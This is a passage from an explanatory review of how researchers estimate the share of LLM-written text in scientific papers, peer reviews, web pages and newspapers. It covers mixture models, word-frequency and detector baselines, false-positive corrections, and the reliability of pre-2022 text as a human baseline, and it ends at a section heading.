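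Nobody knows whether the error has grown like this. The 2022 tests are good evidence that scientific writing was changing slowly compared with the difference between human and LLM prose, but they don't measure how unaided writing changed after 2022, once scientists were reading LLM text every day. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that projections from old text become less reliable as more time passes since ChatGPT's release.

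Mixture models are in one respect more exposed to this than word counts are, because Liang and colleagues keep P fixed, whereas the word-count studies usually extend an earlier trend. If a word that LLMs favor was already becoming more common and continues to do so, the increase pushes α up. Saad and Ting's astronomy estimate rose steeply when they held expected frequencies at their 2020 level. They used a different model, and the effect on Liang and colleagues' estimates could be smaller, because those estimates use the whole vocabulary and some words will have drifted the other way. Fitting P on text up to November 2022 would shorten the gap between the baseline and the text being measured by almost two years, but the gap would still be four years for text written at the end of 2026.

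### The model and prompt behind Q

The apparent size of the baseline error also depends on Q. Liang reports a second set of peer review estimates, which use GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write the LLM reviews but keep the same human reviews for P. The table gives the results for NeurIPS, another machine learning conference.

| NeurIPS reviews | Q from GPT-4 | Q from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
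| 2020 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 2021 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 2023 | 9.1% | 13.7% |

With Q from GPT-4, the four years before ChatGPT look stable. The steady rise described earlier appears only with Q from GPT-3.5. A change in human vocabulary affects the estimate only if it involves words that distinguish Q from P, so reviewers may have been moving towards words more typical of GPT-3.5 than of GPT-4. A flat record before 2022 therefore shows that the baseline was stable only for the Q used, and a researcher who changes the LLM has to check it again.

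Using GPT-3.5 also raises the later estimates, from 10.6% to 16.3% for ICLR 2024 and from 16.9% to 24.0% for EMNLP 2023. Liang treats the results as consistent because both versions show the same jump after ChatGPT's release. The trends do agree, but the estimated share for ICLR is about 50% higher with GPT-3.5.

Tests on mixes of known proportions help explain the difference. Each column after the first shows the model's estimates for ICLR 2023 reviews mixed with LLM reviews.

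| True LLM share | Q from GPT-4, GPT-4 text | Q from GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 text | Q from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| 15% | 14.7% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

When Q comes from GPT-3.5 but the text comes from GPT-4, the estimate is almost five points too high over much of the range. If the ICLR 2024 reviewers who used an LLM all used GPT-4, the 16.3% estimate corresponds to a true share of roughly 11.6% and the 10.6% estimate to roughly 10.1%, so the two versions nearly agree. This fits Liang and colleagues' advice to build Q from the LLM that authors most likely used. That advice was easier to follow in 2023 than it is now, because ChatGPT received about three quarters of the traffic to such tools.

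Estimates in tests with two other models, Llama 2 and Claude 2.1, were also fairly close to the true shares. But each test used the same LLM for both Q and the machine text in the mix, so the tests don't show how accurate the estimates are when authors use a different model.

The prompt used to generate the machine text can matter as much as the model. In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) built their LLM sample by giving GPT-3.5 real abstracts with the instruction "Revise the following sentences". For the human side, they averaged word frequencies from May 2018 to June 2021 and assumed these would have stayed the same without LLMs. Their analysis also included words that LLMs avoid. GPT-3.5's revisions cut "is" by 14% and "are" by 17% in computer science abstracts, and both words became more than 10% rarer in real abstracts during 2023.

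For computer science abstracts in early 2024, Geng and Trotta estimated about 35%, while Liang and colleagues' method gave 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. A plausible reason is that light revision keeps more of the author's wording than writing a paragraph from an outline does. In the one-word example, if revision raises the word's rate from 1% to only 3%, the observed 1.8% implies that α is 40%, compared with 20% when the LLM rate is 5%. The studies also measure somewhat different things, since Liang and colleagues estimate a share of sentences, while Geng and Trotta estimate the overall strength of ChatGPT's style in the abstracts.

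Errors in the baseline also have a larger effect on α when Q is close to P. If human use of the word rises from 1% to 1.2% and nobody uses an LLM, the true α is zero. The model would still estimate it at 5% if the word's rate in LLM text is 5%, and at 10% if that rate is 3%.

Geng and Trotta call their result "impact" rather than a share of abstracts, and note that it could exceed 100% if authors' prompts change the text more than their own did. When they tested the method on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten under a different prompt, most of the estimates were too high. Liang and colleagues' estimates were much less sensitive to the prompt. In their peer review tests, a new prompt lowered the estimate only from 23.3% to 22.2% when the true share was 25%. But both of their prompts asked for a complete review, so the test doesn't cover the difference between writing a review and revising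 one.

An α of 20% therefore means that the collection looks as if 20% of it came from the procedure that produced Q. Authors could have had an LLM write a fifth of their sentences from outlines or lightly revise many more. Word rates alone can't fully separate these cases, and estimating how many people use LLMs requires other evidence, such as surveys.

Q also becomes outdated. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites later work by Geng and Trotta, who found that some words associated with ChatGPT have since declined while others have kept rising. If writers delete "delve" from their drafts, or newer models use it less, a Q from 2023 will overstate how often LLM-assisted text contains it, and α will be too low. An outdated P can make α too high, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

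### Borrowed distributions

Building P and Q takes work, but Liang and colleagues have published theirs for others to use. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) applied ready-made distributions for computer science abstracts to full papers and peer reviews from machine learning conferences. They calculated α for each document separately and counted those above 15% as LLM-assisted. At the latest ICLR in their data, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers passed that threshold.

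Reviews differ from abstracts in ways unrelated to AI. Reviewers praise, object and ask questions, and they use many words that authors rarely put in an abstract. The model's word distributions come only from human and LLM abstracts, so some of these differences may be counted as LLM writing, while others could hide it. For example, "commendable" is one of the strongest signs of an LLM in a review, but it's probably too rare in abstracts to affect the model's estimate much. Without a test on reviews, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

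Liang and colleagues were more careful about applying a model fitted to one kind of text to another. The model they fitted to ICLR reviews worked almost as well on reviews from NeurIPS and a robotics conference, where it estimated the AI share of human text at 1.8% and 2.4%. They fitted a new model for Nature reviews, and for papers they modelled abstracts and introductions separately.

The borrowed baseline may also be too recent. Sharma and colleagues say it comes from abstracts published before November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues fitted their human distribution on papers from 2020, so the 2023 date may be a mistake. If it's correct, P could contain some LLM text, which would lower every estimate. With 5% LLM text in P, for example, a true share of 25% would be estimated as 21%.

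Applying the method to single documents is also a problem, because Liang and colleagues designed it for large collections. A conference review averages about 26 sentences, so 15% of it is about four sentences, and a few phrases typical of LLMs might be enough to pass the threshold. A full paper has far more sentences, so it is less likely to get a high α by chance. An author who uses an LLM only for the abstract and introduction may also stay below 15%. The figures therefore don't show that reviewers use LLMs eight times as often as authors.

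Sharma and colleagues mainly want to know whether reviewers who use LLMs rate papers differently, and baseline errors could affect this comparison too. They found that LLM-assisted reviews gave human-written papers ratings about a quarter of a point higher. But human reviewers who like a paper may use more of the words LLMs favor, such as "innovative" and "comprehensive". The method would then flag favorable human reviews more often than critical ones, making LLM-assisted reviews seem more generous than they are. Researchers could check this by applying the borrowed distributions to the public ICLR 2023 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and seeing whether the flagged reviews already gave higher ratings.

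## Running detectors on old text to measure their errors

A mixture model estimates the share of LLM text in a collection without labelling individual documents. Studies that use detectors label every document and count the flags, so they have to allow for wrong labels. Running a detector on old text measures one of its two error rates, the false-positive rate.

### Turning flags into prevalence

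The flagged texts are the AI texts that a detector catches plus the human texts that it wrongly flags, so

```
flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate
```

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides leaves prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate) on the right, so

```
prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)
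```

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It has the same form as the formula for marker words, with a detector's flag in place of a word.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.725 flags 30% of a collection. If its false-positive rate is 1%, prevalence is 0.29/0.715, or 41%. If the rate is 10%, prevalence is 0.20/0.625, or 32%. Researchers who used the lower rate when the higher one was true would overestimate AI use by nine percentage points. The same mistake matters more when the detector flags fewer texts. With 12% flagged, the estimate is 15% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one.

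Researchers can't use old text to measure a detector's sensitivity, which accounts for more of the uncertainty in prevalence estimates as AI text spreads. If the detector really catches 85% of AI texts, a flag rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1% imply a prevalence of 35% instead of 41%. With 12% flagged, the same change in sensitivity lowers the estimate by only two points.

### Different error rates for different kinds of text

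In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing the amount of LLM-generated material among them. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak checked whether review and position papers contain more of it than other papers. They ran two methods on titles and abstracts: the mixture model that Liang and colleagues developed for peer reviews, and Pangram's commercial detector.

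Pangram flagged nothing in computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, but the mixture model estimated 13.1% LLM text for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. A likely reason is that this version of the model relies on adjectives, and review papers may always have contained more of the adjectives LLMs favor, such as "comprehensive". The study doesn't test this explanation.

Elazar and Antoniak corrected each group's estimate with that group's own error rate. They assumed that the method misses no LLM text, which simplifies the formula to the one that lowered Liang and colleagues' computer science estimate from 22.5% to 20.6%.

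The corrected estimates for 2023 to 2025 are 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for the rest. These imply uncorrected figures of about 32% and 16%, so the correction shrinks the gap from about 16 points to 7. Using the 1.9% rate for both groups would have left the estimate for reviews at about 30% and made arXiv's policy look much better supported than it is.

The correction assumes that the method misses no LLM text. If it does miss some, the corrected figures are too low. The correction also assumes that the 13.1% still applies to reviews that people write without AI in 2025, as Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge.

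Pangram flagged none of the old papers, but its false-positive rate may not be exactly zero. A detector that flags none of 1,000 old papers, for example, could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%. An error rate that low would hardly matter here, because Pangram flagged 43.3% of review papers and 23.3% of other papers in 2025. Computer science has far fewer reviews than other papers, so these rates imply about 4,800 LLM-written reviews that year and 26,800 other LLM-written papers. The figures describe abstracts better than whole papers. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58%.

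### Errors on short texts

Many detectors average a score over a text's tokens, which are words or parts of words. An average over few tokens varies more by chance, so more short human texts end up above a fixed threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for this. If a threshold gives a known false-positive rate at length n₀, the rate at length n is

```
1 − Φ( z × √(n / n₀) )
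```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the threshold's distance from the average human score, in standard deviations, at the original length. For a false-positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. At half the length the rate becomes 5%, and at a quarter of the length it becomes 12%.

The formula assumes that human texts of all lengths have the same average score. This was true for Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. Janga and Zhan set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of human passages of 200 tokens. At that threshold, it flagged 17% of human passages of 50 tokens and 29% of those of 10 tokens. For a simpler detector that uses one language model, the false positive rate fell to 1% at 10 tokens, because short human passages had lower average scores. Researchers therefore can't assume that the rate rises or falls on shorter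 texts, and have to measure it on old texts of the same length as those they are studying.

The error rate also depends on the type of text. At one threshold, the simpler detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-token Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages of the same length.

Length also matters when researchers split documents into parts. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written statements from the British parliament and motions from the Swedish one. They trained a classifier on texts from before the LLM era, mostly from 2014 to 2020, and on LLM versions of the same texts. They made these versions by having an LLM summarize each text and then write a full text from the summary. They kept British texts from 2021 and Swedish texts from the 2021–22 session out of the training data to measure false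 positives.

They classified each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph, counting a text if the classifier flagged at least one paragraph.

| Britain / Sweden | Britain, whole text | Britain, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 / no data | 0.13% | 2.35% | – | – |
| 2022 / 2021–22 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 / 2022–23 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 0.11% | 1.66% |
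| 2024 / 2023–24 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 / 2024–25 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 / 2025–26 | 2.12% | 15.45% | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The paragraph method finds more partial use of LLMs, but each extra paragraph adds another chance of a false flag. In tests, the classifier wrongly flagged 6.2% of British paragraphs. At that rate, an eight-paragraph text would have a 40% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. Suvanto and colleagues therefore ignored paragraphs of fewer than 30 tokens and those with scores close to the threshold, which lowered the false-flag rate for British texts to 2.35%.

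In each country, the false-positive rate for whole texts is based on a single wrongly flagged text. In Britain, that was one of roughly 770, so the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. The share of whole British texts flagged was below that in every period up to 2025, and only the 2026 figure clearly shows LLM use. The evidence for a rise in Sweden is much stronger, because the control period has about 3,000 motions and the share flagged had passed 1.8% by 2023–24.

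The study doesn't measure how many LLM paragraphs the classifier misses in real texts. Assuming it misses none (a sensitivity of 1) gives a lower bound on the share of texts with at least one LLM paragraph, which is 13.4% in Britain in 2026 and 8.5% in Sweden in 2025–26. Both figures assume that the false-positive rate hasn't risen since the control period.

### Five million web pages

The web contains far more kinds of text than a parliament's records, so one error rate is even less likely to fit all of it. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, using the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as controls. They aimed to draw 20,000 sites from each snapshot, oversampling sites that many others link to, and then weighted the results to match the whole archive.

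They ran Pangram's open model on every page and Binoculars on pages that contain English. On the old pages, both detectors had false-positive rates above the 1% set on benchmarks, and the excess varied by kind of page. All rows except the second cover English-only pages.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Bilingual pages | 28.5% | 2.8% |
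| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

With the benchmark false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.725, the correction would have attributed 38% of bilingual pages from before ChatGPT to AI. The false positives cluster on particular sites, which suggests the detector reacts to page templates more than to the writing. Benchmarks of essays and articles wouldn't reveal this problem.

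The two detectors also respond to length in opposite ways. Binoculars makes more errors on short pages, as Janga and Zhan's formula predicts. The open Pangram model, a classifier trained on labelled examples, makes the most errors on the longest pages. Pages of 300 words or more grew from 49% to 54% of the archive over the study, so even this shift could slightly change an average error rate. The team's model uses false-positive rates that vary by page language, length and kind of site.

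Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivity on benchmarks of known AI text. The open Pangram model detected 89.9% of the fully AI-generated English texts, but some of these came from a collection that Pangram had used for training. Without that collection, the figure was 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have lowered the prevalence estimate by about a fifth. For other languages, the model detected only 36.3%, so each page it flags in those languages represents almost three AI pages.

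The team then fitted a statistical model that estimates prevalence and both error rates together. Its prevalence estimate for August 2026 is 23.6% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The estimates are 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for bilingual pages and 17.0% for pages without English.

The control years provide a check on the model because its estimates for them should be close to zero. Its estimates for 2019 still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well other sites link to a page's site. Hardly any of that can be real AI text, so the model is counting some false flags as AI use. The error is small compared with 23.6%, but too large to ignore in any group of pages where AI text is rare.

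The model's sensitivity estimates also differ greatly from the benchmark results. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of AI text on the benchmarks, but its estimated sensitivity on web pages in the control period is only 4.6%. One reason is that Binoculars flags few of the recent pages that Pangram flags. A detector that catches 4.6% of AI pages and wrongly flags about 3% of human ones provides little information, so the prevalence estimate depends almost entirely on Pangram.

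The published diagnostics for the open Pangram model imply a sensitivity on English pages of at least 97% in the control period and above 90% afterwards. If the true sensitivity is closer to the 72.5% from the benchmarks, the same flags imply over a quarter more English AI pages than estimated.

### Why a change in error rates can look like growth

Visokay and colleagues' model lets each error rate change once, at the start of 2022, because people may now design and write web pages differently and newer LLMs produce different text from the ones used to make the benchmarks.

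The model starts from the assumption that a small change is more likely than a large one. Under that assumption, a false-positive rate of 4.5% would probably change to somewhere between roughly 2% and 11%, and a sensitivity of 72.5% to between 62% and 81%. The data can move the estimates outside these ranges, and the estimated changes in sensitivity are well outside them.

A detector can flag the same share of pages in very different situations. In each row of this table, it flags 25%.

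| True AI share | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 4.5% | 55.5% |

Without recent pages of known origin, researchers can't tell which row is right. Allowing only a single step helps, because one step can't explain a flag rate that keeps climbing for years. The five snapshots between January 2022 and ChatGPT's release also help show how large the step was, since there was still little AI text on the web at that time. But if human pages have gradually become more likely to trigger the detector, the model will count the extra flags as growth in AI use.

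When the team allowed no change after 2021, the estimate for August 2026 rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. The 15 versions with a single change gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%.

In a smaller trial, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next. The estimate for the end of the period then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how fast the rate could drift, and prevalence appeared to decline in the most recent snapshots. They couldn't tell from the data whether drift or a single change was closer to the truth. They therefore say their estimate holds only if the false-positive rate changed once. Their 95% interval, 1.5 points wide, doesn't include this uncertainty.

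It is much more certain that AI text has grown than exactly how much of it there is. The version of the model that held prevalence constant and let only the error rates change had by far the worst fit. It could explain the rise in flags only if Pangram performed worse than chance on English pages.

The English-only estimate also varies less than the overall one. It is between 32.2% and 33.6% in every version with a single change, and 33.0% with none. Removing the change mainly affects the other pages. In otherwise identical versions, it raises the estimate from 20.2% to 27.8% for bilingual pages and from 14.8% to 22.3% for pages without English. The team reports only an overall result for the drifting version, a trial with fewer pages, so the English-only estimate might also be different if the error rate had changed gradually.

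### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, starting in January 2021. The open Pangram model flagged about 1% of the pages from before ChatGPT's release and 10% of those from July 2026.

Correcting Pew's 10% flag rate for detector errors still leaves it far below Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for English-only pages. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the corrected prevalence is 12.6%. For the corrected prevalence to reach 33% at the same false-positive rate, the detector's sensitivity would have to be as low as 28%.

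The choice of pages matters more. As Search Engine Journal points out, Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI. Pew also gave the detector all the text on a page, while Visokay and colleagues removed menus and similar material and dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters left. They calculate that without these steps their detector would flag roughly 13–19% of English pages. The steps therefore account for most of the difference from Pew's 10%. Visokay and colleagues describe the range as bracketing Pew's figure, but all of it is higher.

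The cutoff may explain the rest. Pew chose one that made the open model's results match those of Pangram's commercial detector. It may be stricter than the cutoff Visokay and colleagues used, since it falsely flagged only about 1% of old pages, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages for theirs. The pages differ, so the comparison isn't exact. A stricter cutoff would also miss more AI text, but Pew doesn't report the sensitivity at its cutoff, so nobody can fully correct its 10% from the published figures.

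Pew's figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is 35%, compared with 10% overall, because it leaves out older pages. If the 35% applied to all newer pages, including undated ones, then only about a quarter of the English pages in the archive would be newer than ChatGPT. If the true proportion is larger, the detector must flag undated new pages less often than dated ones. That would make sense if many of the dated pages are articles and blog posts.

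Small differences between types of site also need a comparison with old pages. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 9.4% of .com pages and 1.0% of .edu pages. The .edu figure comes from about 16 flagged pages out of 1,571. At the rate it flagged pages from 2021 and 2022, the detector would have flagged about eight of the 1,571 even if none involved AI. Subtracting the old rates raises the ratio of .com to .edu from about 9 to about 16, but neither ratio is reliable with so few flagged .edu pages.

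### Studies of new pages and articles

Other studies count only newly published text.

| Study | Texts | False-positive check | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page per site | Four months before ChatGPT | None | About 35%, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Articles from before ChatGPT | False positives only | Nearly half, early 2026 |
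| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Earlier tests on news text | None | 9.1%, summer 2025 |

Dolezal and colleagues ran a commercial version of Pangram on 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, ending in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the AI share before ChatGPT was essentially zero, so false positives would add little to the measured share of 35%. Missed AI text is a larger concern. If Pangram caught 90% of AI text, for example, the true share would be 39%.

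This result and Pew's 35% don't confirm each other, although Pew describes them as broadly in line. Dolezal and colleagues measured sites that were new in 2025, while Pew measured dated pages from a period of more than three and a half years that were still online in July 2026. AI use was rarer in the first of those years, so if Pew's detector flags 35% of the dated pages on average, it must flag more than 35% of the newest ones.

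The marketing firm Graphite reports the highest share of AI text because it counts the kind of page where AI is most useful. Search Engine Journal describes the sample as articles and listicles of at least 100 words. Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* reports that Graphite's 2025 study tested the detector on articles Graphite had generated itself and on articles from before ChatGPT. The test on generated articles measures how much AI text the detector catches, but only for the models and prompts Graphite chose. Visokay and colleagues' comparison of the studies reports that Graphite then corrected for false positives but not for missed AI text. Its estimate is therefore too low if the detector misses much.

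Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing. The team, which includes Pangram staff, relies on earlier tests for the detector's error rate. Pangram's own test found a false-positive rate of about 0.001% on news text, and a separate study found 0.08%. At the higher rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false positives.

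These rates come from test collections, and the open Pangram model's error rate on the web was several times its benchmark rate. The commercial detectors seem far more reliable on old text, since Pangram's latest version flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from Visokay and colleagues' control years. If a similar rate holds for newspapers, false positives barely affect the 9.1%. They could matter more for individual papers. The detector flagged only 0.7% of news articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, so with a false-positive rate of 0.08%, more than a tenth of those flags would be wrong.

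Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with another commercial detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. The two agreed on 98% of the articles that Pangram labelled human and 78% of those it labelled AI. This suggests that "human" labels are more consistent between detectors than "AI" labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because both detectors could be wrong about the same article.

Another set of articles, by individual reporters, tests the detector more directly on old text. Pangram detected almost no AI use in their work from before 2023, while its average for 2025 was over 40%. The detector evidently didn't misclassify these reporters' usual style as AI writing, but the older articles don't test how it would classify a style that has changed since then.

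## Checking the old text itself

Word counts, mixture models and detector tests all use old text as a known sample of human writing. This works only if people wrote the text, its date is right, and it resembles what people would write today without AI.

Writers often compare text from before 2022 to low-background steel. Nuclear tests, starting in 1945, contaminated new steel with fallout, so scientists who needed very low background radiation used older steel from ships. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, built a shielded room with roughly 30 cm of hull plating from the scrapped battleship USS Indiana, according to Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, applied the comparison to text used to train AI models, and Swan, in *Lab Babble*, applied it to the Internet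 Archive's stored web pages.

The comparison with old steel suits training data better than measurement. Steel from 1940 still blocks radiation as well as it ever did, but a baseline of old text has to represent what people write now, and it does this less well each year as subjects and style change.

Physicists can measure how radioactive a piece of metal is before they use it, but researchers have no independent test for AI use in text, because the obvious tool is the detector they are trying to check. Manufacturers can also now make clean steel, such as the custom-made stainless steel with very little radioactive cobalt used in the PandaX-II dark matter experiment. The equivalent for text would be new writing by people known to have worked without AI, but such collections are small. One that Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors has only 95 texts of this kind.

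### Archives with a fixed date

John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, runs a website called Low-background Steel, which lists collections from before AI text became common. One of them is the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of every active public project on the software-hosting site GitHub, which the company made on 2 February 2020 (GitHub, 2020). Nobody can revise that copy, so its date is very reliable. However, most of it is computer code, so it is a poor baseline for essays or news.

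The list also includes wordfreq, Robyn Speer's database of how often words appear in many languages. It covers text up to about 2021. Speer has stopped updating it, partly because AI text on the web now distorts the counts and partly because X and Reddit no longer provide their data freely. Even with a perfect AI filter, researchers would struggle to collect the same mix of sources for 2026, so a comparison with wordfreq would partly measure the change in sources. Because wordfreq is a single snapshot, it also has no trend that researchers could use to project later word frequencies.

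Text could be unrepresentative long before AI was a concern. According to ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.4*, when Speer added Reddit comments to the database, he included only those in English. Most of the Italian comments were spam, and most of the Japanese ones came from English speakers learning Japanese.

### Machine text from before 2022

Some text from before 2022 is output from GPT-2, released in 2019, or GPT-3, released in 2020, that people posted online. Counting it as human makes a detector's false-positive rate look too high, because correct detections are recorded as errors.

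Suppose a share m of the old sample is machine text, and the detector catches it as often as it catches recent AI text. Using the inflated false-positive rate in the Rogan–Gladen correction then gives

```
estimated prevalence = (true prevalence − m) / (1 − m)
```

The detector's error rates cancel out, so a better detector wouldn't reduce this error. If m, the share of the baseline text that is AI-written, is 5%, a true prevalence of 30% is estimated as 26%, and a true prevalence of 10% as 5%. The error is much smaller if the detector seldom recognises the older models' output, because that output then hardly changes the measured false-positive rate.

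LLM text can distort a word-count baseline more, because researchers extend the baseline's trend. Suppose LLMs added half a percentage point to a word's frequency in 2022 and nothing in 2021. If the word was already becoming more common, Kobak and colleagues' rule would raise its expected frequency for 2024 by 1.5 points. Half a point comes from the higher starting level, and the other point from the last yearly rise, which is also half a point larger and which the rule doubles.

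Visokay and colleagues checked how much machine text their control pages contain by taking 670 pages from each of the 30 snapshots from before 2022. They ran Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, on up to 750 words of each page, and it flagged 2 of the 20,100 pages. The open Pangram model had flagged 1,593 others, but Pangram 4 found no AI passages in any of those. This is good evidence that the open model's flags on old pages are mistakes.

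Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages, so the underlying flag rate is probably below 0.04%. Even if it caught only half of the old machine text, less than 0.1% of the pages would be machine-written, too little to affect an estimate of 24%. It is unclear whether Pangram 4 can detect text from models that old. The team's figures imply that it caught about 87% of the AI texts in RAID, a benchmark made mostly with models from around 2023. RAID contains some GPT-2 text, but the team doesn't report a separate result for it.

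The overlap between detectors provides a second check. Among 1.77 million old pages containing English, the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would be 5,422. If 1% of the pages had been machine text, and both detectors had caught it at their benchmark rates, the number flagged by both would have more than doubled. But Binoculars seems to catch only about 4.6% of AI pages on the web. At that rate, both detectors would have flagged about 590 of the 17,700 pages in that hypothetical 1%, so this check is much weaker than the benchmark rates suggest.

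### Translation, paraphrasing and templates

Other kinds of software also produced text before 2022. Authors ran drafts through machine translation, and some used paraphrasing programs that replace words with synonyms. The paraphrasing programs left phrases such as "counterfeit consciousness" in published papers in place of "artificial intelligence".

A study of LLM use can reasonably count text made with older tools, such as machine translation, as unassisted, as long as people keep using those tools. The baseline becomes misleading when they switch to LLMs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old pages are machine-translated, and a detector flags 30% of those and 1% of the other 900, for an overall false-positive rate of 3.9%. If the owners of those 100 pages start translating with an LLM, the false-positive rate on the remaining human pages is 1%. If the detector flags 72.5% of LLM-translated pages,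 researchers who still subtract 3.9% would estimate that about 6% of pages involve LLMs, when 10% do.

Page templates can lead to the same error, and they may cause many of the false flags on old web pages. A website may put different product or place names into the same few sentences on thousands of pages. In Visokay and colleagues' control sample, the open Pangram model flagged 7.9% of old English-only pages on the most central sites, which include platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix, but only 2.7% on the least central. If site owners replace templates with LLM text, the old false-positive rate will overstate the rate for the remaining human pages.

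If the old pages contain almost no LLM text, as the Pangram 4 check suggests, these changes in older software are probably a larger problem for web baselines than GPT-2 is, though nobody has measured their effect.

### Which date counts

A text can have several dates, and they don't all show whether its author could have used ChatGPT.

| Date | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Which tools the author could have used | Authors rarely record it |
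| Submission | A first version existed by then | The author may revise the text later |
| Publication | When readers could first see the text | It can be months after writing, and a website owner can change it |
| Last edit | When someone last changed the text | A one-word correction can give an old text a new date |
| Crawl | This exact version existed by then | The text may be many years older |

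The crawl date is the safest date to use for a baseline. A copy that Common Crawl made in 2020 can't contain text written in 2023, whatever date the page displays. Visokay and colleagues use such copies. The dates are also precise, since a typical snapshot takes about two weeks to collect.

Downloading pages in 2026 that carry a 2020 date is much riskier. The owner may have rewritten a page with ChatGPT and kept the original date, or given a new page an old date to make the site look established. Papers can have the same problem because preprint servers let authors post revisions, so the latest version of a 2021 preprint may contain text from 2024. The first version is safer. If LLMs have since rewritten 4% of the text in a baseline, the formula above gives 6% when the true prevalence is 10%.

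Old text with a new date puts human writing into the recent sample, which lowers the measured share of AI text. This can happen when a site moves to new software and stamps every article with the date of the move. The Pew study found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. If a fifth of all the pages dated after the release were actually older and showed no signs of AI, the share among the rest would be 44%.

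Publication delay also means that some papers published after ChatGPT's release were written before it, without an LLM. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 19% of full biomedical papers from 2023 were LLM-assisted. If half of those papers had been finished before the release, the share among the other half would be 38%. The delay matters less once most published papers were written after the release, but published figures still lag behind current LLM use. If the share of new manuscripts written with LLM help rises by one percentage point a month, and publication takes eight months, a journal's latest figure will be eight points behind. Authors who use an LLM to revise a paper after peer review would narrow this gap.

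The version of a text that researchers use can matter even when no AI is involved. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared manuscripts by non-native English speakers with the same manuscripts after professional editing. They ran 13 detectors on pairs from 2018 to 2022 and counted every flag on these texts as a false positive. The table shows three of the results.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
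|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An error rate measured on edited journal articles could therefore be too high or too low for unedited preprints, depending on the detector. The manuscripts aren't a perfectly clean baseline either, because the period they cover includes the first month after ChatGPT's release and the editing company let its editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors.

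### What survives

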